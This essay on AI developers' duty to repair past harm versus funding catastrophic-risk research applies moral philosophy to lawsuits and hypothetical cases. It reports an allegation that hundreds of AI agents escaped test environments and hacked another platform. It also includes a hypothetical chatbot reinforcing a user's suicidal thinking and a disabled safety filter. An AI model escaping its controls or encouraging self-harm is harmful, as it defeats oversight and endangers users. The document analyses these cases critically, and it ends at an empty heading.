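# What AI developers owe for harm already done, and whether reducing future risk can count toward it

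## The claim that AI companies must repair harm first, and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend money on preventing disasters that future AI systems might cause. Some of them also face claims from people who say that an AI product has already injured them or their families. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one example. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, human control of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company in San Francisco on 1 December 2026. One plaintiff, a father in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT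 contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son. The courts are still considering arguments such as OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

The grants for research on young people may help protect other children, but they do not compensate a family that has already lost a son. If the allegations are true, the company may owe that family something that research cannot settle. Many people think that causing an injury creates a stricter duty than the general duty to do good. Applied to AI, this view leads to the *repair-first claim* that a developer must remedy harm it has caused before work on catastrophic risk counts as meeting its obligations.

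### The terms

If a driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the driver has *harmed* the cyclist, that is, left the cyclist worse off than they would otherwise have been. The harm is *wrongful* because the driver breached a duty to the cyclist and had no good justification or excuse. Not all harm is wrongful. A bakery that draws customers away from the bakery next door makes its rival worse off, but few people would say that it wronged the rival. Similarly, a translator who loses work to a language model is worse off, but whether the developer wronged the translator depends on further facts, such as whether it trained the model on the translator's own work without permission.

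Before the accident, the driver had a *duty not to harm*, which means not injuring others or exposing them to unjustified risk. The driver breached that duty by running the light, even before the car hit anyone. After the accident, the driver has a *remedial duty* to repair or compensate for the harm, because the driver caused it. A pedestrian who saw the crash may also have reason to help, but only under the *duty of beneficence*, the general duty to do good for others whether or not one has harmed them. The driver's payment is called *rectification* and the pedestrian's help is called *aid*, though the two can look the same if each consists of paying the hospital bill. *Corrective justice* is the part of justice that concerns righting a wrong between the person who did it and the person who suffered it, so it does not apply to the pedestrian, who did neither.

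The driver's remedial duty is also a *directed duty*, meaning that the driver owes it to the cyclist in particular and wrongs the cyclist by failing to pay. The cyclist can demand the money or release the driver from the duty. A duty to give something to charity is usually *undirected*, so no particular charity is wronged when the money goes elsewhere.

The *stringency* of a duty is how hard it is to justify breaching it and how much it can require someone to sacrifice. Most people would say that the driver must pay the hospital bill even if it comes to two months' wages, but would not ask the same of the pedestrian. Intuitions like this give the repair-first claim much of its appeal.

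*Catastrophic risk* from AI is the risk of very large future harm, such as mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes catastrophic risks simply as risks of large-scale harm, with examples that include bioterrorism and autonomous warfare. *Catastrophic-risk reduction* is work meant to lower the chance of such harm. This work is not necessarily beneficence, because a developer that builds the systems that create the risk may only be keeping its duty not to harm, like a driver who has the brakes checked. If so, an argument that repair takes priority over beneficence would not settle whether repair takes priority over catastrophic-risk reduction.

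### Three readings of the claim

The words "before" and "counts" in the repair-first claim are both vague, so people who accept it may be accepting quite different things. Suppose a developer owes injured users $40 million and plans to spend $100 million this year on reducing catastrophic risk.

On the *payment-first* reading, the developer may not spend any of the $100 million until the $40 million has reached the victims. This is a severe demand, because if the claims take five years to resolve, the safety work must wait five years, and longer if a new injury occurs in the meantime. A defender could soften the rule by letting the developer start the safety work once it has put $40 million into a trust for the victims, but this would concede that the payment only has to be secured first, not delivered first.

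On the *separate-accounts* reading, the developer may spend the $100 million on safety work today, but it would still owe the victims $40 million tomorrow, even if that work prevented a pandemic. Similarly, a borrower who donates to a hospital does something good but still owes the whole loan. This reading rules out offsetting (making up for harm in one place by doing good or lowering risk in another), but it doesn't require repair to come first. A developer with enough money could pay for both at the same time.

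The *extra-weight* reading applies only when the developer cannot do both repair and safety work, for example because it has only $100 million. It gives repair more weight than its benefits alone would justify. Let *r* be the benefit of repair to the victims, *s* the expected benefit of the safety work the developer would give up, and *w* the weight. The developer should choose repair when *w* × *r* is greater than *s*. If *w* is 1, repair has no priority. If *w* is 5 and *r* is 10, the developer should choose repair over safety work worth 40, but not over safety work worth 60. If *w* is infinite, the developer should always choose repair, which is also what payment-first requires in cases of conflict. Putting both kinds of benefit on one scale is a simplification, but it shows that the claim "repair has priority" omits the most important number, *w*.

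A rich developer may rarely have to choose between repairing past harm and reducing future risk. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor says the foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across its programmes, one of which is AI resilience.

Someone might object that a five-year delay in safety research could end far more lives than a five-year delay in compensation would damage. This is a serious objection to the payment-first reading, but it doesn't apply to the separate-accounts reading, which doesn't require a delay. A safety researcher could accept separate accounts without giving up any projects.

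### What the critics have said

Since 2023 several researchers have criticised the prominence of catastrophic risk in public debate. Most of them argue about where the public and regulators should direct their attention. That is a separate question from what a developer owes to the people it has injured, and in what order, but the two are easy to confuse because the same examples illustrate both.

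Buolamwini (2023), in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from a memoir published that October, pointed to people whom AI systems falsely classify as criminal suspects and to self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly. In a line from the same memoir, which AIPressRoom reprinted, Buolamwini calls existing harmful systems more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". That ranking of dangers is disputable, because the fact that a harm is real settles how likely it is but not how large. Someone who expects a large enough disaster can accept every example and still rank the dangers the other way. Buolamwini's practical work is closer to repair. Strickland, in *Why AI should move slow and fix things*, describes how Buolamwini launched the Algorithmic Justice League, promising that it would fight for people whom AI systems had harmed.

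*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) goes further towards setting out companies' duties. "Stochastic Parrots" was a 2021 paper that warned about the language models behind chatbots. The statement, dated 31 March, answered an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It objected that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". It called for rules that force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and for the people most affected to have a say. It also called for builders to be "accountable for the outputs produced by their products". Accountability might well include paying victims, but the statement does not call for payment, and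 it sets no condition that a company must meet before it funds safety research.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist who had also signed that statement, returned to the theme in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in the February 2024 issue of Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and the use of artists' and authors' work as training data without payment. Several of these would be ordinary grounds for compensation, but Hanna and Bender address policymakers and ask for sound research and policy based on it. They argue that the companies' own research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

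In an April 2024 post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues asked for "AI justice" alongside AI safety, and for partnership with the communities that AI harms. In their journal paper, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), they ask people to take existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) seriously together with other urgent concerns. A developer could meet that request by dividing its attention better, without paying anyone.

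The proposal closest to the repair-first claim predates all of these. In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that reparation should guide how people build and adjust machine-learning systems, and when they scrap them. Such systems would work to undo harm in how goods such as jobs or loans are distributed and in how technology depicts people. Most work on the ethics of algorithms aims instead at fairness, roughly the idea that a system should not treat some groups worse than others. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue at book length that attempts at fairness keep failing, and that repair and redress should replace it as the field's foundation.

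Davis and Williams put repair before fairness, but they do not compare it with reducing catastrophic risk. They also treat algorithms as an entry point for wider social change. Much of the injustice they want to repair is older than any AI company, whereas a developer has a remedial duty only for harm it caused itself. An AI company could therefore have much to do under algorithmic reparation but owe little in corrective justice, or the reverse.

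None of these critics states the repair-first claim in full. It combines Gebru and colleagues' argument that builders are accountable with Davis and Williams's argument that redress takes priority, and adds that safety work should earn no credit until the harm is repaired. The closest argument to that last part comes from lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. That objection is to a broken promise, so it would not apply to a company that kept the promise but compensated none of its victims.

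### The reply from people who work on catastrophic risk

In August 2023, Brauner and Chan (2023) gave the strongest short reply, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both had helped to prepare the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which AI professors and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argue that present harm and future catastrophe share two causes. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their designers intend. For example, one health system's algorithm was supposed to allocate care by need, but it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The second cause is competition with little accountability, which rewards companies for releasing systems before they have checked them properly.

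Because present and future harms from AI have common causes, some remedies can address both. Brauner and Chan suggest independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, human oversight of critical decisions, and shifting money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. They compare this to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and present disasters while preventing worse weather later.

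This argument answers the complaint about attention well. It also counts against the payment-first reading, because it gives a reason to do both kinds of work at once. But it doesn't count against separate accounts, as one of Brauner and Chan's own examples shows. The Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles it had made with AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding that they repay large sums. Audits might protect other families from the same treatment, but the families already ruined would still need their money.

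Events have since strengthened the point about common causes. In November 2026 four advocacy groups alleged, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), that hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another organisation's online platform. Bernard and Hendrix note that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident, which involved the company Hugging Face. Such an incident has a victim who may have a claim to repair, and it is also a small instance of the loss of control that critics in 2023 called imaginary. Those critics separated real present harm from hypothetical future harm. Human extinction is still a forecast, but loss of control now belongs partly in the first group, and a company that investigates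 such an escape is doing safety work on an injury it has already caused.

Other researchers have looked for a position between the camps. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from before November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes, so extinction did not dominate the research, whatever attention it got in the press. Kasirzadeh would still consider catastrophes but focus on the risks that engineers can already measure, partly because visible results now would help sustain long-term work. This view puts people at risk today first, but its reasons for doing so don't depend on who harmed them.

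Harding and Kirk-Giannini take an even more neutral view, counting any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether it concerns biased algorithms or bioterrorism. They want people to judge all such projects on their merits. If a project's merit is just the amount of harm it prevents, then having caused an injury gives a company no extra reason to spend its money on that injury. The claim that companies must repair harm first depends on there being such a reason.

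## When causing an injury creates a duty to repair it

On most views, an agent has a duty to repair only if someone was harmed, the agent contributed to the harm, and the agent was at fault. These conditions are harder to apply to an AI developer than to a driver who runs a red light, because the developer acts through software, customers and contractors.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act has to leave someone worse off to count as harming them. Some think it is enough for the act to put someone in a bad state, even if they would otherwise have been in a worse one. Siba Harb and R. J. Leland used this wider definition to argue that exploiting poor people harms them even when they gain from the deal. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) was willing to call this a kind of harm. But exploiters usually don't create the need they take advantage of, so Barry thinks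 they have less to answer for than people who injure others.

The loss must also be wrongful. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, explains that a loss can be wrongful even if the act was permissible, provided the act infringed the victim's rights. On the usual test, an agent is at fault only if they could have acted otherwise and could and should have known that the harm might happen.

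### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

*Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), by Barry and Øverland, gives a detailed account of contribution to harm as part of a debate about what rich people owe the world's poor. It replaces the traditional distinction between doing and allowing harm with a distinction between doing, enabling and allowing it. In their example, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. Sue does harm if she pushes the cart. She allows harm if the cart is already rolling and she could stop it with a rock but doesn't. She enables harm if she takes away a rock that is about to stop it.

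Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out the two tests behind this classification. The first is whether the explanation of Sue's involvement includes something she did, which Barry and Øverland call a relevant action. The second is whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the injury. Pushing the cart passes both tests and standing by passes neither. Taking the rock away passes only the first, because no chain of physical causes runs from Sue through the cart to Bill. Nearly everyone agrees that pushing is doing harm and standing by is allowing it, whatever Sue knew or intended. People disagree about taking the rock away, and they are more likely to say Sue did harm if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone.

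Barry and Øverland think the distinction matters morally because of what they call *giving rise to cost*. Without Sue, Bill would have been safe in the cases where she pushes the cart or takes away the rock, but not where she stands by. They conclude that people who enable harm must bear more of the cost of dealing with it than people who allow it. People who do harm must bear still more, because they have more control over whether anyone gets hurt. A reviewer of *Responding to Global Poverty* on the University of Notre Dame's website doubted that cost can explain the distinction, since working out who gave rise to a cost already requires knowing how each person was causally involved. This is a fair objection to their explanation, but it doesn't undermine the distinction itself.

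Enabling harm can still be very serious. Barry gives the example of a rich country that sells weapons to a dictator, who uses them to terrorise the population. Barry thinks that knowingly giving someone the means to do harm is a particularly bad way of contributing to it.

Woollard accepts much of this account but finds both tests underdeveloped. The explanation of a failure to act can include an action, as when a parent is playing with a puppy and so is late to collect the children. Barry and Øverland therefore need a rule for picking out the relevant fact about someone's behaviour, and Woollard thinks they haven't given one. Woollard also finds their idea of a causal process too physical. They explain it through energy and momentum, but an online bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence of events.

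Woollard's other criticism concerns ownership. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Barry and Øverland say that Bob enables the death, whoever owns the car. Woollard says that Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, because Bob has removed protection that Victor had a claim to, but only allows harm if the car is Bob's own. Barry replied that ownership affects how wrong Bob's act is but should not affect how it is classified. The classification is meant to help people decide what is wrong, so it should not depend on a moral judgement about who has a right to what.

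The criticism about physical processes matters most for AI. When a chatbot's replies contribute to an injury, they usually do so by changing what a reader believes or wants, which is hard to describe in terms of energy and momentum. Woollard's broader idea of an unbroken sequence fits such cases better.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

A developer might say that a user would have found the same advice elsewhere. Philosophers call a harm *overdetermined* when there were more than enough causes to produce it. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and fatally poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have killed her. No single polluter made a difference, but Barry thinks each contributed to the death and owes compensation. Otherwise, adding five polluters to the five needed to kill her would free all ten from owing anything.

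Barry and Øverland use a story to explain why it is wrong to join in causing a harm when more people take part than are needed to cause it. Polkamp (2019) examines the story in *Individual contributions to collective harm*. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into a lake until the water covers an island and Robinson drowns. Suppose each person adds one load and forty loads are enough to drown him. If the loads go in one after another, the people who added the first forty killed Robinson and the last eleven did not. If all the loads go in together, all 51 people probably contributed. Tom's reason not to add his waste is the chance that he will be among those who cause the death, and this reason gets stronger as the chance increases and the outcome gets worse.

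It is still weaker than the reason not to cause a death that would not otherwise happen. Suppose Susan, one of the ten river polluters, can save two other people by dumping her waste. Barry thinks she may do so if she knows Sally will die anyway, but not if Sally would otherwise survive.

Polkamp points out that this account gives no reason for restraint to someone who knows they will be the forty-first to tip. It also gives very little when each contribution is tiny, as when one person drives a petrol-hungry car for fun and adds slightly to climate change. More fundamentally, Polkamp asks why belonging to a group that causes harm makes an individual's own act wrong. Barry replied that people generally think such a group owes its victim compensation and that each member may be made to pay towards it, which would be hard to justify if no member had done anything wrong. The reply is persuasive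 for ten polluters and less so for millions of drivers, but a large AI developer's contribution is seldom as small as a single driver's.

Barry adds that people can owe compensation even for acts they were right to do. If Susan had to dump her waste to keep her job, she might have been justified, but she would still owe Sally something. Likewise, if the user relied on the chatbot's advice, the developer's breach may be less serious because similar advice was available elsewhere, but the developer still owes the user compensation.

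### Responsibility without fault

If a justified act can create a debt, fault may not always be necessary. In the 1998 lecture *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré, a legal philosopher, argued that people are responsible for the unintended results of what they do, even when they are not to blame. This *outcome responsibility* creates a duty to try to put things right. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger, for example, should apologise, help them up and, if necessary, take them for treatment. In some cases, an acknowledgement and an apology are enough.

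Honoré argues that outcome responsibility is fair mainly because people must take "the rough with the smooth". Those who control a situation and stand to gain from it should also bear the losses, and they cannot claim credit for good results while denying responsibility for bad ones. He applies this to businesses and states as well as individuals. On this view, a developer that takes credit when its chatbot helps a patient recognise an illness would also have to accept some responsibility when it misleads another patient.

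Stephen Perry, a legal theorist, used Honoré's idea to explain tort law, the law under which injured people claim compensation. Goldberg and Zipursky call his effort impressive in *Tort Law and Responsibility* (2014). Fault remains important in Perry's account because both the injurer and the victim may be outcome-responsible for an accident that each could have foreseen and avoided. Fault then helps decide which of them should bear the loss.

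Zellentin also denies that outcome responsibility alone creates a duty to repair, because the loss must be wrongful too. Zellentin distinguishes two arguments for making blameless people pay. The first is that everyone benefits from a rule of strict liability, under which whoever causes the damage pays. This argument works only for the future, since it would be unfair to apply a rule to people who acted before it existed. The second is that the damage resulted from the agent's own choices, which can be true with or without a rule. The distinction matters for AI because companies released many products before anyone had settled what they would owe if something went wrong.

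Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, relies less on causation and more on people's need to count on each other. Adams describes four ways to become responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault: making a contract or promise, doing something dangerous, being in charge of something dangerous, and belonging to a family or community. In one example, Ed, a builder, contracts to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. He makes no mistakes, but strikes, accidents and bad weather delay the work. Ed still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and may have to accept less money, because he took on the project's risks along with the freedom to run it and the chance of profit.

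A driver makes no such contract but does something dangerous. If a pedestrian runs into the road and the driver hits them, the driver must stop and get help even if the accident was entirely the pedestrian's fault. A bystander also has some duty to help, but Adams thinks the driver's is clearer and stricter because it extends the driver's existing responsibility to protect other people from the car.

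Employers are responsible for dangerous workplaces in a similar way. Adams thinks they should help injured workers even when the worker was careless, because everyone is careless sometimes and the employer's project made an ordinary slip so harmful. Employers can meet this responsibility by buying insurance, so it need not ruin them.

A chatbot could count as dangerous in Adams's sense, which requires only a small chance of serious harm to others. If a product seriously injures one user in a million each year and has 100 million users, its developer should expect 100 such injuries a year. The developer may be right to release the product anyway, but Adams argues that a developer that does so should plan to help the people who get hurt.

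### When nobody is sure what caused the harm

Often nobody can show that a developer contributed to a particular injury. Making the developer pay anyway may take money it did not owe, but letting it off may leave someone it did help injure without help.

Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, considers this problem for people in acute need abroad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and civil courts also worry about holding the wrong person liable. Barry thinks ethics should set a much lower standard when the possible victims are desperate, so that agents who merely suspect they contributed substantially to someone's acute deprivation should try to address it.

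The standard might vary with how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the developer contributed, *V* the harm to a victim who wrongly goes without help, and *A* the harm to a developer that wrongly pays. Paying has the lower expected harm from error when *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *V*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should pay when it is more likely than not that it contributed. If going without help is nine times as bad, it should pay when the probability is above 10%.

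If the standard of evidence is very low, the duty starts to look like aid. A large company could suspect that it had some part in thousands of misfortunes, and if it had to pay for all of them, it would be paying more because the victims needed help than because of anything it did. A sensible compromise is to require urgent help and an honest investigation when there is reasonable suspicion, and full compensation only when there is better evidence. This fits Barry's reasoning, which is about acute deprivation and so supports paying for a suicidal person's treatment more strongly than paying a novelist a disputed licence fee.

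The developer often also has the best evidence, such as records of conversations and results of safety tests. If it refuses to examine that evidence or let anyone else examine it, the resulting uncertainty does not justify leaving the victim to bear the loss.

### What redress involves and why it may not happen

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) study AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the data, models, computing power and products behind an AI service. They distinguish four responses to harm. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* corrects it, aiming to return the person to their earlier state, *reparation* compensates for it, and *prevention* reduces harm before it occurs. They think a victim would ideally benefit from all four. The repair-first claim uses "repair" more broadly, to include compensation.

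For redress to happen, the necessary parties must agree to the remedy, or someone must compel them, and the remedy must be physically, technically and legally possible. Hopkins and colleagues call these conditions consensus and achievability.

They illustrate the difficulties with an invented hospital case. One company's software transcribes what doctors say, and another company's model uses patients' records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription better overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. As a result, the sepsis estimates become less accurate, doctors respond less to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. The company that made the model may not know the transcription company exists.

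If a single company owned the whole system, it could find and correct the error more easily, but it would have little reason to admit fault, and the hospital would find it expensive to leave. If many separate companies competed, the hospital could switch to another sepsis model, though the new one might rely on the same faulty transcripts. Patients could sue, but only if someone could trace the error. If one company controlled the models and another ran the patient records, the records company could see both the change in the model and its effects on patients, which might help it catch the problem.

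Hopkins and colleagues warn that each company can blame another until the harm seems to be nobody's fault. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how this could happen, not how often it does. Like the ten polluters, several companies can still each owe something even if the victim cannot work out which of them to ask. Divided control makes it harder for the victim to get what they are owed, and it gives a company that understands the system a reason to help the victim trace what went wrong.

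### A user whose suicidal thinking a chatbot reinforced

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several months that he wants to die. Its replies agree that his family would be better off without him and discourage him from talking to them. He attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries.

The developer trained the chatbot, released it and kept it running, and the chatbot generated the harmful replies. The developer's involvement therefore includes a relevant action, whereas it might resemble a bystander if the chatbot had only failed to suggest a helpline. On Woollard's account, an unbroken sequence could run from the replies through the man's thinking to the attempt, and the developer would then have done harm. If Barry and Øverland's more physical test rules out such a sequence, the developer enabled the harm, which still counts as contributing to it.

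The developer could answer that the man made his own decision. Honoré notes that people often stop tracing causes when they reach a voluntary act. Stopping there is harder to justify if the man's judgement was impaired by a crisis and the replies had made that crisis worse. The developer could also say that the man was already suicidal and might have made the attempt anyway. This may be true, but it would not show that the replies played no part.

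If the developer knew from its own tests that the chatbot's safeguards weakened in long conversations, and released it anyway, it was at fault and owes the man treatment and compensation. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, Adams's argument still supports help with the costs of recovery, and Honoré's supports at least an acknowledgement and an apology. In either case, the developer should stop the chatbot from replying in this way. If another company built the app and removed the model's safeguards, that company owes a share, perhaps the largest. The man's relatives may wish they had noticed, but they did not contribute to the harm and owe no compensation.

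### A stranger attacked by someone a model helped

Suppose a man uses an AI model to plan an assault on a woman, then carries it out and injures her. The attacker does the harm and owes her full compensation, while the developer at most enables it.

How much the developer owes depends largely on what it knew. A country that sells weapons to a dictator knows what he is likely to do with them. A developer usually knows only that a few of its users are dangerous, which makes it more like a shop that sells kitchen knives. But if its staff had already flagged the man's account for threats and left it open, the developer would be at fault and would owe the woman part of the compensation. If the man has no money, the developer might owe more than its fair share. Barry makes this point about polluters, doubting that one polluter could pay only a tiny fraction when the victim cannot collect from the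 rest.

If the man used the model's answer, the developer contributed to the injury even if he could have found the same information in a library, though the developer's breach may then be less serious. The developer did not contribute if he read the answer but ignored it, however badly the model behaved.

Suppose instead that the developer had switched off a filter that would have blocked the request. It is better to say that the developer enabled the attack, because the dangerous help came from its own model and switching off the filter was part of how it supplied that help. On Woollard's view, this might look like Bob driving his own car out of the boulder's path, which only allows harm, but Bob had nothing to do with the boulder.

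### A data labeller injured while working for a contractor

Suppose a woman works for a contractor that supplies labelled data to a developer. She reads descriptions of child abuse all day to help train a filter to recognise them, and she develops post-traumatic stress disorder. The contractor hired her, set her shifts and offered no counselling. The developer selected the texts, wrote the instructions and set the price and the deadline.

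The contractor employs her, so Adams's argument applies to it directly. It owes her treatment and lost wages even if she ignored advice to take breaks. Whether the developer owes her anything depends on how much it controlled. In Adams's building example, Ed and his subcontractors share the risks, but Ed has a larger share because he runs the whole project. A developer that dictated the material and the pace, and paid too little to cover counselling, is in Ed's position. A developer that bought finished labels from a contractor with its own methods has a smaller share, and possibly none if it had no reason to suspect bad conditions.

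Barry distinguishes between exploitation and giving rise to cost. If her complaint is that the pay was low, both companies may have exploited her poverty, but they did not create it. They did give rise to her disorder, because she would not have it if she had never done the work. The companies might point out that she was better off with the job than without it, but neither a good wage nor her need for the money would cancel that injury.

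The two companies may have agreed that the contractor will pay all such claims. That agreement can settle which of them pays in the end, but the woman wasn't a party to it, so it doesn't reduce what the developer owes her. The developer could have protected her better by requiring the contractor to insure its workers against psychological injury.

### Residents breathing exhaust from a data centre's generators

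Suppose a developer rents computing power from a company that runs gas generators beside a neighbourhood, and more children there develop asthma. The physical process is clearer here than in the other three cases, because the exhaust travels from the generators to the children's lungs. The company does harm by running the generators, as the developer would if it owned the site and ran them itself. As a customer, the developer contributes to the harm by paying for the computing power, and it bears more responsibility if it knew about the exhaust or pressed the company to start before cleaner electricity was available.

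A motorway and three factories may also pollute the air. If the generators and these four sources emit equal amounts, and any three of the five are enough to cause the illness, the operator can truthfully say that the children would have become ill without its generators. The other four polluters can say the same, but if Barry is right about the river, all five owe compensation. Each one's fair share would be a fifth, though the operator might have to pay more if some of the others cannot. If instead every extra unit of pollution makes some children sicker, the operator no longer has this excuse, because its generators did make a difference.

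The operator may also have a permit, and the data centre may do more good than harm. Those facts could justify running the generators, but the operator may still owe the residents compensation, just as Susan may owe Sally compensation after dumping waste to save her job.

The hardest problem is that nobody can tell which children would have had asthma anyway. Barry's lower standard of proof suggests that the operator and the developer should pay for air monitoring and medical care for all the exposed children, without waiting for proof in each case. Stopping the harm is technically simple, since the operator can fit filters or switch to grid power, but the residents may need a regulator or a court to compel the change because they have no contract with either company and cannot take their business elsewhere.

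## Why repairing harm might come before helping others

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross made an influential case that the duty to repair harm is stronger than the duty to help a stranger. He rejected the idea that people have only one basic duty, to produce as much good as possible, and listed several: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to return favours, to see that people get the happiness they deserve, to do good to others, to improve oneself, and not to injure anyone. He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but another duty can outweigh it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the appointment to help the victims of an accident.

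Ross thought that no general rule could rank all these duties and that people have to judge each case. But he considered the duty not to injure others more binding than the duty to do them good, and he attributed "a great deal of stringency" to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning favours. For example, he thought one should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person even if breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, but should break it if the difference were much larger. If repair works the same way, its weight *w* is greater than 1 but not infinite, so Ross would support the extra-weight reading of the repair-first claim but not the payment-first reading.

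Ross considered these duties self-evident to anyone who had thought about them enough. That won't persuade someone who sees no reason to help one's own victim before an equally injured stranger.

### Douglas's principle and its six possible grounds

In *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification Over Aid?*, Douglas (2010) looked for a reason to put repairing harm before helping others. Douglas examines the principle that people should prioritize rectifying harm they have wrongfully caused over aiding similarly placed people they have not harmed, unless weighty enough reasons count against it. A stranger is similarly placed if they are in the same position as the victim, apart from the cause, and would benefit just as much from help. The principle therefore doesn't require someone who has scratched a billionaire's yacht to pay for the damage before rescuing a drowning child.

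A developer could give its victims priority either by paying them before it helps anyone else, or by helping victims and others at the same time but giving the victims more. Douglas is drawn to the principle that victims should have priority but isn't sure it is true, and tests six reasons that might support it.

Anne, a reckless cyclist, knocks Ben over and rides away. Leaving him there seems wrong, perhaps because it shows that she doesn't care about what she did. In a second version, a gust of wind knocks Claire over at the same moment and injures her about as badly. Anne can help only one of them and chooses Claire. According to the principle she has acted wrongly, yet she may care about Ben as much as she cares about Claire. In a third version she also apologises profusely to Ben, so she can't lack regret either. If she still wrongs Ben by helping Claire, a bad attitude doesn't explain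 why. Saying that she disrespects Ben's special claim on her assumes that he has one, which is the point in dispute.

Perhaps Ben has a special claim to help because Anne violated his rights, which the wind cannot do. Douglas asks why a violation of rights should create a special claim when bad luck does not, and knows of no answer that wouldn't support the principle directly, without mentioning rights. This is a fair criticism of special claims as an explanation, but it doesn't show that Ben has no such claim. Ross would have said that explanations have to stop somewhere.

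A third argument starts from the common view that avoiding harm matters more than giving an equal benefit. Suppose the collision costs Ben 10 units of well-being and harm counts double, so Anne's score is −20. If she helps Claire by 10 units, her score rises to −10. But if she compensates Ben for his full loss, she arguably cancels the harm and her score returns to zero. She should therefore help Ben.

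Douglas doubts that repair returns Anne to zero. Ben lost only 10 units, so the other 10 must reflect something wrong with harming him besides the loss. Compensation makes up for the loss but doesn't change the fact that she ran into him, so her score would be −10 whichever person she helped. Douglas allows an exception for theft, because a thief who returns a bicycle also stops depriving the owner of their property, which was part of the wrong. A driver who injures someone's leg can only compensate them for it.

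The fourth ground is that morality would demand too much if people had a strict duty to relieve every burden, so the strict duty covers only burdens they caused. But morality could also be made less demanding by weakening everyone's claim to help, without singling anyone out. A defender might add that repair usually demands less of the helper than aid does, because victims tend to be nearby and remorse makes the effort easier. Douglas points out that it would then be more efficient to tell people to help whoever is nearest, whoever they feel remorse about, or whoever they can help with the least sacrifice. A rule about remorse would also excuse people who felt none.

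Deterrence has a similar problem. If people know they will have to repair the harm they do, they have a reason to be careful. But they would have just as much reason if they had to either repair the harm or help someone else in the same position, provided both were equally burdensome. Deterrence depends on the burden to the wrongdoer, and it doesn't seem to matter who benefits.

Douglas thinks only the last ground might succeed. It draws on outcome responsibility, the idea that people own the results of what they do. Honoré and Perry argue that without outcome responsibility, people would have no continuing history or character, and so would hardly be people. As Douglas reads them, someone who owns a harmful result and was also at fault has a duty to repair it. The argument doesn't extend to aid, because if people also owned misfortunes they had nothing to do with, they would find it harder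 to see themselves as causing some events and not others.

This gives Anne a reason to help Ben that doesn't apply to Claire. But Ben comes first only if Anne's reasons to help Claire are weaker than her reasons to help him. Most people think there is some duty to aid strangers, and the argument from agency doesn't determine how strong that duty is.

### Reasons that survive the injury

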